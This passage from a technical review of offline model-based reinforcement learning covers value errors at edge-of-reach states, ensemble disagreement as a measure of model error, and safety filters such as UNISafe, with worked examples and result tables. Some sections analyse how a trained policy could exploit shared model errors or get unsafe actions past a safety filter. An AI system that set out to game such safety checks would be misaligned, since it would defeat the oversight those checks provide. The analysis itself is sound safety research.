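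The second is a toy problem in which a point moves around a plane. The researchers trained with the true dynamics but cut the rollouts from 30 steps to 10. Performance improved for about 25 passes of training. Then the policy began to move toward places where the value estimates had never been corrected, and after about 160 passes it was reaching edge-of-reach states. The value estimates exploded, and the final policy ignored the reward. When the researchers supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from a toy problem where the researchers could calculate the correct values.

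The third is that MOPO's penalty tends to be high where RAVL detects poorly trained values. Sims and colleagues suggest that penalties work by accident, because model error and edge-of-reach states are both more common far from the data. The correlations are only 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on the three datasets they report, so neither measure is a good substitute for the other.

### Pessimism about values

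RAVL keeps the short rollouts and drops the penalty on the model. It trains several Q networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates at s′ in every update. The networks start from different random weights, and their estimates converge only at states that training corrects. At edge-of-reach states the estimates stay spread out, so the lowest is usually well below the average. In the example with the pit, the ten estimates might range from −15 to 20. RAVL would use −15, so the robot would have no reason to go there.

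RAVL averages 96.0 on the nine datasets with the true dynamics and 93.8 with the learned models. Once the value estimates are under control, a perfect model adds about two points, which is good evidence that model error lowers scores only slightly on these benchmarks. RAVL ignores model uncertainty, yet with learned models it averages 77.3 on all 12 datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE.

Sims and colleagues caution that the models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, and that the two problems could occur together elsewhere. Their own results from camera images suggest this, since RAVL did better there with a penalty on model uncertainty than without it, so they kept the penalty. A video model of a candy bag is probably closer to the camera-image case than to a model of a walking robot that uses a few exact joint angles.

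### Later evidence

The NEUBAY experiments, which used learned models and no penalties, support the diagnosis. Lowering the threshold for stopping a rollout removes the most uncertain predictions. At the strictest threshold, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets, and the estimated values rose far above the actual returns. If model error were the main problem, removing those predictions should have helped.

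Longer rollouts also let model errors build up. Park, Park and colleagues try to limit this in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* with a model that predicts the result of a whole action sequence at once, so each prediction depends on fewer earlier ones.

Some similar failures come partly from the model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, studied MBPO, the method that MOPO builds on, in a setting where the policy keeps collecting real data. On several simulated robots, MBPO never improved on random behaviour, while the same learning algorithm without model-generated data did well. Using a perfect model helped, but in four of six tasks MBPO still learned no faster than the algorithm without model-generated data.

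A year later, however, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced much of the failure to how MBPO trains its model. The model learned to predict states and rewards together, even though their numerical scales were very different. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, its predicted rewards stayed near zero, so the value estimates were much too low. The model also predicted changes in the state instead of the next state, which made its predictions less certain. Correcting both problems let MBPO beat the algorithm that uses no imagined data in five of seven tasks where it had failed. Variants that filter or penalize uncertain predictions had failed in the same way until they got both corrections.

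### What carries over to safety values

Sims and colleagues studied returns, so the rest of this argument is an inference from the safety equation and not an experimental result.

LatentSafe also trains on short imagined rollouts, so it could have edge-of-reach states too. But V(z) can never exceed the state's margin ℓ(z), so overestimates can't compound and drive the values up without limit.

The cap gives no protection, however, if a state is doomed but hasn't failed yet, because its margin is still positive. Suppose that a tipping bag now goes through three stages before the candy falls out, each with a margin of 0.5, and that nothing can save it. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of −1 for the spill, the correct values of the three stages are −0.59, −0.72 and −0.85. If rollouts reach the second stage only on their last step, its value remains an untrained guess, say 7. The first stage then gets

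V = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × min{0.5, 7} = 0.5

A guess of ten billion would give the same 0.5. Because 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.3, the filter allows the jerk that starts the bag tipping. The candy spills even though the transition model and the failure classifier are both correct.

Longer rollouts help less here than with returns. LatentSafe sets γ to 0.9999 in its experiments, so the value estimate at the end of a 256-step rollout keeps 97% of its weight, compared with 8% at γ = 0.99. Rollouts have to reach the failure before the values of earlier states can reflect it. Recordings of failures make this much easier, because rollouts can then start from states where failure is already unavoidable and correct their values. The candy experiment had 150 recordings of spills. This correction would be weaker for a rarer kind of accident with a long delay between the mistake and the damage.

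RAVL's remedy should also work for safety value networks. A developer could train several and use the lowest estimate, though this would cause more interventions where the networks disagree for harmless reasons.

A certificate with this flaw isn't valid in the model, the weakest of the three senses of "valid", so a developer can find the flaw without moving the robot. They can start the fallback policy in states with positive safety values, run it in the model for much longer than the training rollouts, and see whether the classifier detects a failure. Certificates that count failures over full-length imagined runs don't have this problem because they don't use a learned value. Edge-of-reach states might still make the policy worse, but the count would include the resulting failures.

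### Which failures are evidence of model exploitation?

The question can be answered for any policy by comparing three numbers: the learned estimate of its return, its average return over full-length runs in the model, and its average return in reality. The values are wrong if the estimate differs from the return in the model, whereas a difference between the returns in the model and in reality is an error in the model. Many experiments report only the learned estimate and the real return. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), for instance, found that the value estimates of agents trained offline stay far from their real returns. It treats this as a sign of a mismatch between imagined and real rollouts, but adds that value estimates learned this way are biased anyway.

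The Doom controller is clear evidence of a wrong model, because the evolutionary search used no value estimates. The growing gap in WoVR is also evidence of a wrong model, because it was between two success rates, not between a value estimate and a result. The decline that Kidambi and colleagues saw when they trained without pessimism is probably evidence too, because MOReL's long rollouts leave little room for errors in the final estimate.

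MOPO's half-cheetah failed to learn to jump without the penalty, and this result is much harder to interpret. The policy had trained on short rollouts and learned values, so errors in either the model or the value estimates could be responsible. A penalty based on the model's true error gave a good result, but that doesn't show which kind of error caused the failure. Model error is largest far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie, so that penalty would have kept the policy away from both. For the same reason, a penalty that scores well on D4RL may suppress bad value estimates but detect model error poorly. A certificate that relies on the penalty to limit model error needs separate evidence that it does.

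## Does ensemble disagreement show where the model is wrong?

Most such penalties come from an ensemble of separately trained world models, four in MOReL and seven in MOPO. The members usually share an architecture and a dataset, but they start from different random weights and train on the recordings in a different order. In some versions, each member also trains on its own random sample of the data. Where recordings are plentiful, training pulls all members towards the same prediction. Where there are none, the training loss doesn't constrain the predictions, so they depend largely on the starting weights and should differ. Disagreement between members is therefore the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data rather than from randomness in the environment.

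### Measuring disagreement

Suppose five members predict that an arm will push a cup by 10, 10, 11, 11 and 13 millimetres. The average is 11. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures disagreement by the variance, the average squared distance from that average, which is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 4)/5 = 1.2. MOReL uses the largest gap between any two predictions, here 3 millimetres. This gap tends to grow with the number of members because a larger ensemble is more likely to contain an outlier, so a threshold that suits four models may not suit ten. MOPO's penalty is the largest spread that any single member predicts. It doesn't measure disagreement, and it can be high even where all members predict the same wide range of outcomes.

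The Jensen–Rényi divergence compares whole predicted distributions. It takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of the members' combined distribution and subtracts the average entropy of the individual ones, which leaves the part of the spread that comes from disagreement. The usual version defines the entropy of a distribution p as −log ∫p², because this has an exact formula for combinations of normal distributions. For two members that predict the same standard deviation σ and averages a distance d apart, the divergence is

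log 2 − log(1 + exp(−d²/4σ²))

If the two members' averages are 2 millimetres apart and σ is 1 millimetre, the divergence is 0.38, out of a maximum of 0.69. If σ is 10 millimetres, the divergence is only 0.005, because both members predict a spread much wider than the gap between their averages.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Two models predict how far a bag of candy will tilt after each of two movements:

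| Movement | Model 1 | Model 2 | True tilt | Error of the average | Disagreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow lift | 20° | 40° | 30° | 0° | 10° |
| jerk | 10° | 12° | 30° | 19° | 1° |

A penalty on disagreement would steer a policy away from the lift, which the ensemble predicts correctly on average, and towards the jerk, which both models get badly wrong. The members' average squared error always equals the squared error of their average prediction plus the variance between them. Disagreement measures only the variance, which for the jerk is 1 out of a total of (20² + 18²)/2 = 19² + 1² = 362.

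*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about groups of AI judges that score answers. The judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all of them share. Finding it takes further assumptions or an outside reference, which for a world model is what happens in reality.

Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they learn from the same recordings. If Nakamura and colleagues had trained five transition models on their Skittles recordings, all five might have predicted that an M&M's bag moves like a Skittles bag. A change in the environment after training can also cause shared errors, and disagreement stayed low in a test with a slippery car. Adding members doesn't help, because it averages out only the errors they don't share. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a ranking system that subtracts a disagreement penalty from its predicted scores, acknowledges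 that the penalty doesn't correct shared bias.

Ensemble members often also share part of their network to save computation. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined the published ensemble for a four-legged robot, in which one large network processes the history and five small ones make the predictions. Each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. When Singh trained separate full models instead, the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps improved by a factor of 1.8, though these ensembles also had more parameters in total.

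When the value networks in an ensemble all train towards the same cautious target, calculated from the whole ensemble, the penalty meant to lower the value estimate can raise it instead. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) found this in 221 of 1,000 small random examples and proved that it can't happen if each network trains towards its own target. RAVL's networks also share a target, but its benchmark scores were good.

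### Ranking errors and measuring them

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the penalties then in use with the models' true errors. They trained ensembles on D4RL recordings and first tested them on recordings of the same robot under other policies. For a second test, they trained policies in the model without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed in the simulator the steps the model had generated for them. The table gives rank correlations between each penalty and the true error. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks predictions perfectly from least to most wrong, and 0 means no relation.

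| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other recordings | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On the half-cheetah, all three penalties were clearly worse at ranking the errors that policies had exploited. On the hopper, they did about equally well in both tests. Two more elaborate measures were almost unrelated to the error on the exploited half-cheetah models.

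Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties detect the largest 1% of errors. The ensemble's variance was higher for a randomly chosen large error than for a randomly chosen ordinary prediction 93% of the time. But large errors are so rare that most alarms were false, and only about 27% were correct when averaged over possible thresholds. The penalties were worse at detecting states far from the data than at detecting errors. This is partly a strength, because a model can be right about unfamiliar states, and a policy can visit those states without harm.

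A good ranking is often enough for a good benchmark score, since the developer can tune the weight λ. MOPO's guarantee also requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error. Singh tested both properties on the four-legged robot. Over 100 predicted steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error and ranked errors better than counting steps, which also works to some extent because errors grow with time.

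The ensemble's disagreement understated the model's error from the first step. If disagreement measured the error correctly, about 68% of errors would be no larger than one standard deviation of the members' predictions. Only 16% were at one step ahead, and 4.6% at 100 steps. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. This factor grows partly because the published code feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them, so their separate errors can't accumulate. When each member continued from its own predictions, the share at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

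A constant λ can correct for a constant factor of 6.6, but the penalty will still be too small on some steps if their errors are far larger than expected from the disagreement. Even after Singh rescaled the disagreement at each horizon, only 84% of errors at 100 steps fell within two standard deviations, when 95% should have. These figures come from one robot with one gait, and Singh didn't train a policy against the penalty.

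### Rollouts that return to familiar states

The robots' models in these tests predicted physical quantities such as joint angles. LatentSafe and most other camera-based methods use latent models, which predict the next latent instead. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) tested whether disagreement works as well for latent models. It used Dreamer, a common method that trains its policy on imagined rollouts of a latent model while continuing to collect real data.

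Berger and colleagues trained Dreamer on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained it five times on each task with different random seeds, for a million simulator steps each time. They also trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent. From the rollouts of each trained model, they chose the ten states with the lowest ensemble disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each. They added a network to translate the latents into body positions, and replayed the same actions in the simulator to find where the body would really have been.

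Ensemble disagreement stayed low and flat from familiar starting points, even as the position error grew. From unfamiliar starting points, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, while the error kept accumulating. When the model received a new image before each prediction, it stayed accurate from familiar starting points, and its initially large errors from unfamiliar ones shrank. Position error therefore accumulates when the model builds on its own predictions. Results were similar for two versions of the model with different kinds of latent.

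Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, meaning that the model's transitions pull rollouts towards latents that were common in training. The ensemble's members agree about what follows these latents because they were trained on many examples of them. A latent model of the candy bag might similarly turn a tipping bag back into an upright one because most recordings show upright bags. Disagreement would then be low even though the real candy was on the floor.

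In two-dimensional plots of the cheetah's latents, a rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the common paths. A comparable model of physical states became unstable instead, which is easier to notice because the ensemble members' predictions diverge. Berger and colleagues call these plots observations, not definitive findings, and the comparison involves only one physical-state task, from another benchmark.

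In imagined rollouts, the model also predicted more reward, on average, than the same actions earned in the simulator, but its reward predictions were accurate when it received new images. The common latents come largely from a trained policy that is doing well, so a rollout that drifts back to them also drifts towards high rewards. The optimizer's curse may contribute, since the policy had trained on these predicted rewards.

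*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in another type of latent model. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the model's error under actions like those of the task policy, but only 0.027 under random actions. Predicted futures also moved towards the training data and away from the real futures, but the results did not establish the full attractor pattern that the researchers had specified in advance.

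These results don't refute penalties like MOPO's outright because, as Singh points out, such a penalty has to cover only the error of each single step, not the accumulated error. Suppose a rollout wrongly turns a tipping bag upright, with a penalty of 0.9 on that step and 0.01 on each of the other 49. The sum is 1.39, so MOPO's upper bound on the failure probability exceeds 1 and correctly certifies nothing. A developer who averaged the penalty over the rollout would get 0.03, and one who checked only the last step would see 0.01, so either might accept the rollout.

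The rollouts from familiar starts are a harder case because their disagreement was never high. Small errors at each step can grow into a large one, as with the gripper whose errors increased by 5% per step. MOPO's theorem accounts for this because it measures errors in total variation, which can be close to its maximum even for a displacement of a few millimetres. The same displacement counts as small in ensemble disagreement, so summing the disagreement over a rollout does not bound the failure probability.

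The evidence is better for models of physical states. It includes Singh's correlation of 0.90 and the practical success of methods that use disagreement to decide where to stop trusting a rollout, such as NEUBAY and the one in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024). But developers have also applied the idea to latent models. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* uses disagreement to mark where a world model is reliable, and *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) uses it to build a safety filter.

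### A predictable collision

Even a perfect measure of model error would not measure danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested what happens when a planner uses model error as a measure of danger. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed with 32 laser beams. At each step, the planner used a world model to compare 50 action sequences and chose the one with the lowest score. The score was mainly the predicted distance to the goal plus λ times a risk signal. Each figure in the table is the share of 200 runs that ended in a collision.

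| Risk signal | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Network trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Shortest laser distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108, and it was slightly negative near moving obstacles. Once the robot has seen an obstacle, its motion is easy to predict, so uncertainty there is low. Uncertainty was higher in open areas with little data. A planner that avoids uncertainty may therefore choose a narrow gap, whose walls the model predicts well, over open ground.

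The increase from 26% to 34% is not strong evidence, because Wang reports no test of the difference. If the two sets of runs were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The runs shared starting positions and obstacles, so a paired test might be more conclusive. The 26% also doesn't match the collision rate of any of the four world models in the paper's main comparison, which ranged from 12% to 38%. The benefit of the other signals is much clearer, although the table doesn't show how often the robot reached its goal.

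In this experiment, the planner's cost included predicted collisions only if the risk signal supplied them, so when the signal was model uncertainty, the cost had no term for avoiding obstacles. A certificate built on MOPO's penalty would add uncertainty to the failures the model predicts, so it would still count a predictable collision as a failure. The experiment is a good argument against replacing predicted failures with uncertainty, but it doesn't show that adding uncertainty to them is useless.

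The laser signals were also based on better information, because the planner calculated them from the observed positions of the obstacles. They still depended on the world model to predict the robot's future position, as did the network trained on collisions. An error in that prediction could make a dangerous plan look safe under any of the signals. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and danger has a sharp boundary, and says that uncertainty penalties give more sensible results in smooth, fully observed tasks.

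### Other warning signs

A single world model can also show signs of error, without an ensemble. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026; a different Wang) trained a video model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three such signs. The first is how much a predicted latent changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of its calculation. The third is how much the prediction varies when it is repeated with different random noise, which resembles ensemble disagreement but uses only one model.

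All three measures had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the quality of the predicted video on 9,000 held-out sequences. These sequences came from tasks the model had trained on, and some of the correlation probably reflects differences between easy and hard tasks. Some of the model's errors resemble the attractor. For example, the model might redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. Re-encoding did respond to unfamiliar tasks as a whole, and its average score fell from about 3.9 to between 1.0 and 1.2 after the model trained on varied recordings of those tasks.

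Hansen and Wang attribute these errors to gaps in the training data's coverage. Sampling all tasks equally in training, regardless of how many frames each had, improved the predicted video. They also searched for action sequences with a high re-encoding score, executed them, and added the results to the training data. After training on 50 such recordings for each of ten new tasks, a planner using the model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.276 before the new training, 0.228 after training on random actions, and 0.362 after training on expert recordings. These differences are uncertain because each task had only three test episodes.

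*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate network on real transitions. Given the current latent, the network estimates how far a predicted next latent would have to move to become a plausible successor. It needs no labels marking which predictions were wrong. In two navigation tasks, it scored a wrong prediction above a correct one 80% and 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It can also show which part of the image is wrong.

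MEND detects predictions of states that couldn't follow from the current one under any action. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that an upright bag stays upright when the arm jerks it. The bag would stay upright if the arm held still, so the predicted state is plausible and MEND would not flag it. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to detect such errors by checking whether the prediction fitted the action, but this check did no better than guessing. They acknowledge that errors may stay among the plausible states in other environments, and they did not test the effect on a controller.

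### Does the penalty select for shared errors?

Suppose an optimizer compares 1,000 plans, of which 50 look much better in the model than they are. The ensemble disagrees strongly about 45 of the 50, and a heavy penalty on disagreement eliminates those. Unless a genuinely good plan scores higher, the optimizer then picks one of the other five, even though the ensemble detected 90% of the errors. Errors that all members share are likely candidates, because they raise the predicted reward without increasing disagreement. The same reasoning applies to the re-encoding score and to MEND. Hansen and Wang's data collection searched for high scores, and so for errors that the score detects, whereas a penalized policy would search for low scores.

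None of these studies measures the effect directly. Lu and colleagues trained their exploiting policies without a disagreement penalty, so training didn't push the policies toward regions where the ensemble agreed. Wang's planner minimized uncertainty, but it compared only 50 candidates at a time, and the study measured collision rate rather than model error. Chen and colleagues trained robot policies against a predicted hallucination score but reported success rates. *OneTrans-GSR* optimizes against a disagreement penalty, but its experiments don't separate the penalty's effect from the effect of using several models.

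The best indirect evidence comes from Kidambi and colleagues' test of MOReL. The value in the pessimistic model never rose well above the true return, as it should have if training had found large errors shared across the ensemble. But MOReL's models predicted physical states, where disagreement works best. The comparison also covered only total returns, which a few dangerous errors would hardly change.

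Researchers could test this more directly in any simulator by training a policy against the penalty, pausing at several points, and replaying the imagined steps on which the ensemble agreed. If the true error on those steps grew during training, the penalty would be selecting for errors that don't cause the ensemble to disagree.

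## Do safety filters that avoid uncertain states prevent failures?

A safety filter can use disagreement to count highly uncertain steps as failures, rather than only to lower a reward. The fallback policy then avoids unfamiliar states just as it avoids spills. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) rebuilt LatentSafe this way in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* and called the result UNISafe.

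In one example, a simulated car has to avoid a round obstacle and a rectangular one. The world model learned from images of earlier drives, none of which entered the rectangle. For a drive into the rectangle, it predicted that the car would vanish and reappear in a safe place. LatentSafe treats this jump as an escape route, so it can classify a car about to hit the round obstacle as safe if the car could drive into the rectangle instead.

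The predicted state after the jump looks like the familiar latents that Berger and colleagues' rollouts drifted back to, so a check of that state alone would find nothing wrong. UNISafe therefore measures uncertainty about the transition, given both the latent and the action.

### How UNISafe works

Seo and colleagues first train a world model and a failure classifier on labelled recordings, as with LatentSafe. They then freeze the world model and train five small networks (ten for the car) to predict its next latent. The uncertainty u of a transition is the Jensen–Rényi divergence between these predictions. An ensemble of full transition models gave less reliable uncertainty estimates in their tests, though they acknowledge that the separate networks may not capture all of the world model's own uncertainty.

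Next they choose a threshold ε using recordings held out of training, 100 of them in the block task described below. For each recording, they find the level of u that 95% of its steps stay under. They set ε to the 96th-lowest of these 100 levels.

The last step replaces the margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u is above ε. Seo and colleagues then recompute the safety value and the fallback policy with the same Bellman equation as before. In operation, the filter intervenes if the proposed action has u above ε or leads to a state with a low safety value. If even the fallback action has u above ε, the robot halts.

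In the candy example, the model wrongly predicted that lowering the arm brings a tipping bag upright, which raised the value of tipping from −0.85 to 0.5. Suppose the networks disagree about this transition and the new margin after it is −1. The false escape then has a value of −1, so the value of tipping returns to 0.05 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.85 and the filter blocks the jerk. If the networks agree on the wrong prediction, the value of tipping stays at 0.5, the filter allows the jerk, and the candy spills.

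UNISafe resembles MOReL with the HALT state counted as a failure, but its threshold comes with a different kind of guarantee.

### What the threshold guarantees

For a new run of the same kind as the recordings, there is at least a 95% probability that at least 95% of the steps have u no higher than ε. This limits false alarms on familiar transitions, but not how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, because the calibration recordings contain no examples of them. Mootz and colleagues calibrate their filter on actions known to be unsafe, so its guarantee limits missed hazards instead.

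If random numbers replaced u, UNISafe's guarantee would still hold, but the filter would flag unfamiliar steps no more often than familiar ones.

In one of the car experiments, the car had to stay out of a region that none of its 1,000 recorded drives had entered. With the calibrated threshold, the filter classed 5% of the truly unsafe states as safe. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, this share rose to 56%. Yet the higher threshold satisfies the guarantee more easily, because it flags fewer familiar steps.

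The paper describes the guarantee as a "component-level" assurance and says that the filter may still fail, and that the model can be wrong even about a transition that counts as familiar. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that new runs resemble the recordings, and training a policy to get past the filter could easily break that assumption.

The same experiment compared several ways of measuring uncertainty. A check of how common the predicted latent is, regardless of the action, missed 44% of the unsafe states. MOPO's measure, the largest predicted spread, missed 12%. The plain variance between the members' average predictions missed 3% but rejected 11% of the safe states, while UNISafe missed 5% and rejected 7%.

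### Results with cars and blocks

Another car experiment used recordings of 1,000 careful drives, which never came too close to a round obstacle, and 50 random ones. LatentSafe classed 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. Over about 10,000 starting states from which the car could still be saved, LatentSafe's fallback policy saved it in 98% and UNISafe's in 97%. But in 181 difficult starts with the car facing the obstacle, LatentSafe saved 63% and UNISafe 82%.

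With 500 or more random drives in the data, the two filters classified states equally well, so the benefit of avoiding uncertain states in this task came from compensating for poor coverage. The researchers also used the car's true position, which a real robot might not have, to switch off the uncertainty penalty when the car left the map, because leaving is safe but unfamiliar.

The block task is harder. A simulated arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained a task policy with Dreamer and recorded 3,000 of its runs to train the world model. They then tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions:

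| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| LatentSafe | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 18% | 28% | 54% |
| UNISafe with MOPO's measure | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| CQL | 33% | 4% | 63% |
| COMBO | 41% | 12% | 47% |

The total-uncertainty version, which uses the plain variance between predictions, had a lower failure rate and lower model error than standard UNISafe, although Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe had the lowest of both. The two-point difference in failure rate could be chance. The total-uncertainty version also left 28% of runs unfinished, and these don't count as failures because the arm toppled nothing before time ran out. Among runs that finished, 25% failed with total uncertainty and 22% failed with standard UNISafe. The ten-point improvement over LatentSafe is much too large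 to be chance.

Seo and colleagues also adapted COMBO and CQL to learn safety values. CQL is a related method that uses no world model and lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. COMBO's filter intervened on 55% of steps but did not reduce failures overall. Seo and colleagues explain that lowering the values directly distorts them, so zero no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones. They had to pick a new cutoff from calibration data. A pessimistic estimate of return can still rank policies well after such a shift, but a filter works only if the boundary is in the right place.

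The Dreamer policy had trained in the simulator for reward, with a penalty for failures, but never with a filter. Since the world model had learned from this policy's own runs, it should have covered the states the policy visits well. Seo and colleagues also tested a policy that imitated 200 safe runs. It failed in 44% of runs without a filter, 51% with LatentSafe and 15% with UNISafe. Another 28% of the runs with UNISafe were unfinished.

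### A policy optimized in a world model

In the most relevant block experiment, Seo and colleagues trained a policy inside a learned model using LOMPO, a version of MOPO for camera images. They used the same recordings and subtracted 0.5u from the reward at each step. Without this deduction, the policy learned nothing useful, mainly because its value estimates were too high.

Even with the deduction, the policy failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% on a harder version of the task with varied block sizes, weights and friction. Adding UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. A hard limit on uncertainty and a fallback policy therefore prevented many failures that a penalty during training had not prevented.

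The filter was less effective here than with the Dreamer policy, however. With the filter, 39% of the LOMPO policy's finished runs ended in failure in the standard task and 47% in the harder one, compared with 22% and 26% for the Dreamer policy. Training against u may have led the LOMPO policy to errors on which the networks agree, as the argument about shared errors predicts. But the LOMPO policy was also much worse to begin with, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. LOMPO trained against an uncertainty estimate of the same kind as the filter's, but not against the filter's decisions.

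### Jenga

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, of which 480 were successes, 90 ended in a collapse, and 150 showed random motion without contact. A person controlled the arm first. UNISafe let them tilt and pull the block freely but stopped movements that risked a collapse.

Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, even though they had given LatentSafe a stricter cutoff to make it intervene more.

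This is a large improvement, but the replayed actions put no optimization pressure on the filter because they don't change when the filter intervenes. Each action is a movement relative to the arm's current position, so after an intervention the rest of the sequence may miss the tower. The sample is also small, and four collapses in 50 replays are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to about 19%.

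### Using the model for one step

UNISafe computes its safety values with the world model and is designed to avoid states where that model is unreliable. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) instead computes safety values without the model and uses it only when the filter chooses an action.

Their filter uses a control barrier function B(x), which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows an action only if it doesn't make B fall too fast. In a simple version, the rate at which B falls can't exceed B's current value, so the limit tightens as the system approaches the boundary. If the proposed action breaks this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest action that doesn't. The filter needs a dynamics model to calculate how each action would change B over the next instant.

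Tayal and colleagues learn B from recorded transitions, with an equation like LatentSafe's. LatentSafe uses the best predicted future over all actions, but they use the future that followed the recorded action, which removes the search that finds false escapes. They also give more weight to estimates that are too low than to estimates that are too high, by nine to one at their usual setting of 0.9. This pulls B towards the best recorded outcomes, so that states aren't judged by the average recorded driver.

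A little of the optimizer's curse remains, because the best recorded outcome may have been luck. For a simulated hopping robot that had to stay below a speed limit, raising the setting from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the average violation cost from 0 to 0.27 and lowered the reward. Tayal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to such lucky transitions.

They measured the effect of model accuracy with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The barrier function was the same each time, and only the dynamics model in the filter changed:

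| Dynamics model in the filter | Average prediction error | Safe runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Learned, full training | 0.015 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Learned, half the training | 0.029 | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| Learned, a quarter of the training | 0.045 | 96.3% | 3.7% |

Tayal and colleagues call this a modest reduction in safety. The last column matters more for a certificate, and the rate there rises roughly eightfold. Only the filter with the exact dynamics would meet a 1% limit.

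The researchers also trained a barrier function through the fully trained model and used the same model in the filter. The share of failed runs rose to 5.4%, from 1.7% when only the filter used the model, for a single step. They attribute the increase to actions missing from the dataset, for which the model supplies misleading training targets.

The task policy in this experiment learned by imitating recordings of random steering, and without a filter it avoided the obstacle in only 49% of runs. It could not search for the filter's mistakes. The failure rates in the table therefore reflect model error with almost no optimization pressure from the task policy.

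### Policies trained against their filter

A policy that trains with a filter in place has many chances to find a weakness in it. If misses were independent and occurred at the rates from the car experiment with 50 random drives, the policy would have even odds of getting an unsafe shortcut past LatentSafe after two attempts and past UNISafe after 14. Training usually involves thousands of attempts, so UNISafe's lower miss rate would not prevent failures for long.

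Two other designs do train the task policy against the safety mechanism. The earlier one is by Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (this Yu is not the lead author of MOPO). Their certificate estimates the worst future violation, so here a value above zero means danger. An ensemble of five models predicts different futures from the same action, and the certificate summarizes them as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then rates the action by

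Z = μ + kσ

and treats it as unsafe if Z is above zero. For example, if μ = −0.3 and σ = 0.2, then Z is −0.1 with k = 1 and the action passes. With k = 2, which covers about 98% of the distribution, Z is 0.1 and a second policy, the shield, takes over.

The task policy trains mostly on imagined steps to maximize its expected return minus λZ, where λ is a learned weight. This puts very direct optimization pressure on Z, because at each update the gradient of Z gives a way to change an action so that it looks safer, whether or not it becomes safer. However, the certificate also changes during training. The robot keeps acting in the real environment (a simulator, in these experiments), the models learn from the results, and the certificate learns from the improved models.

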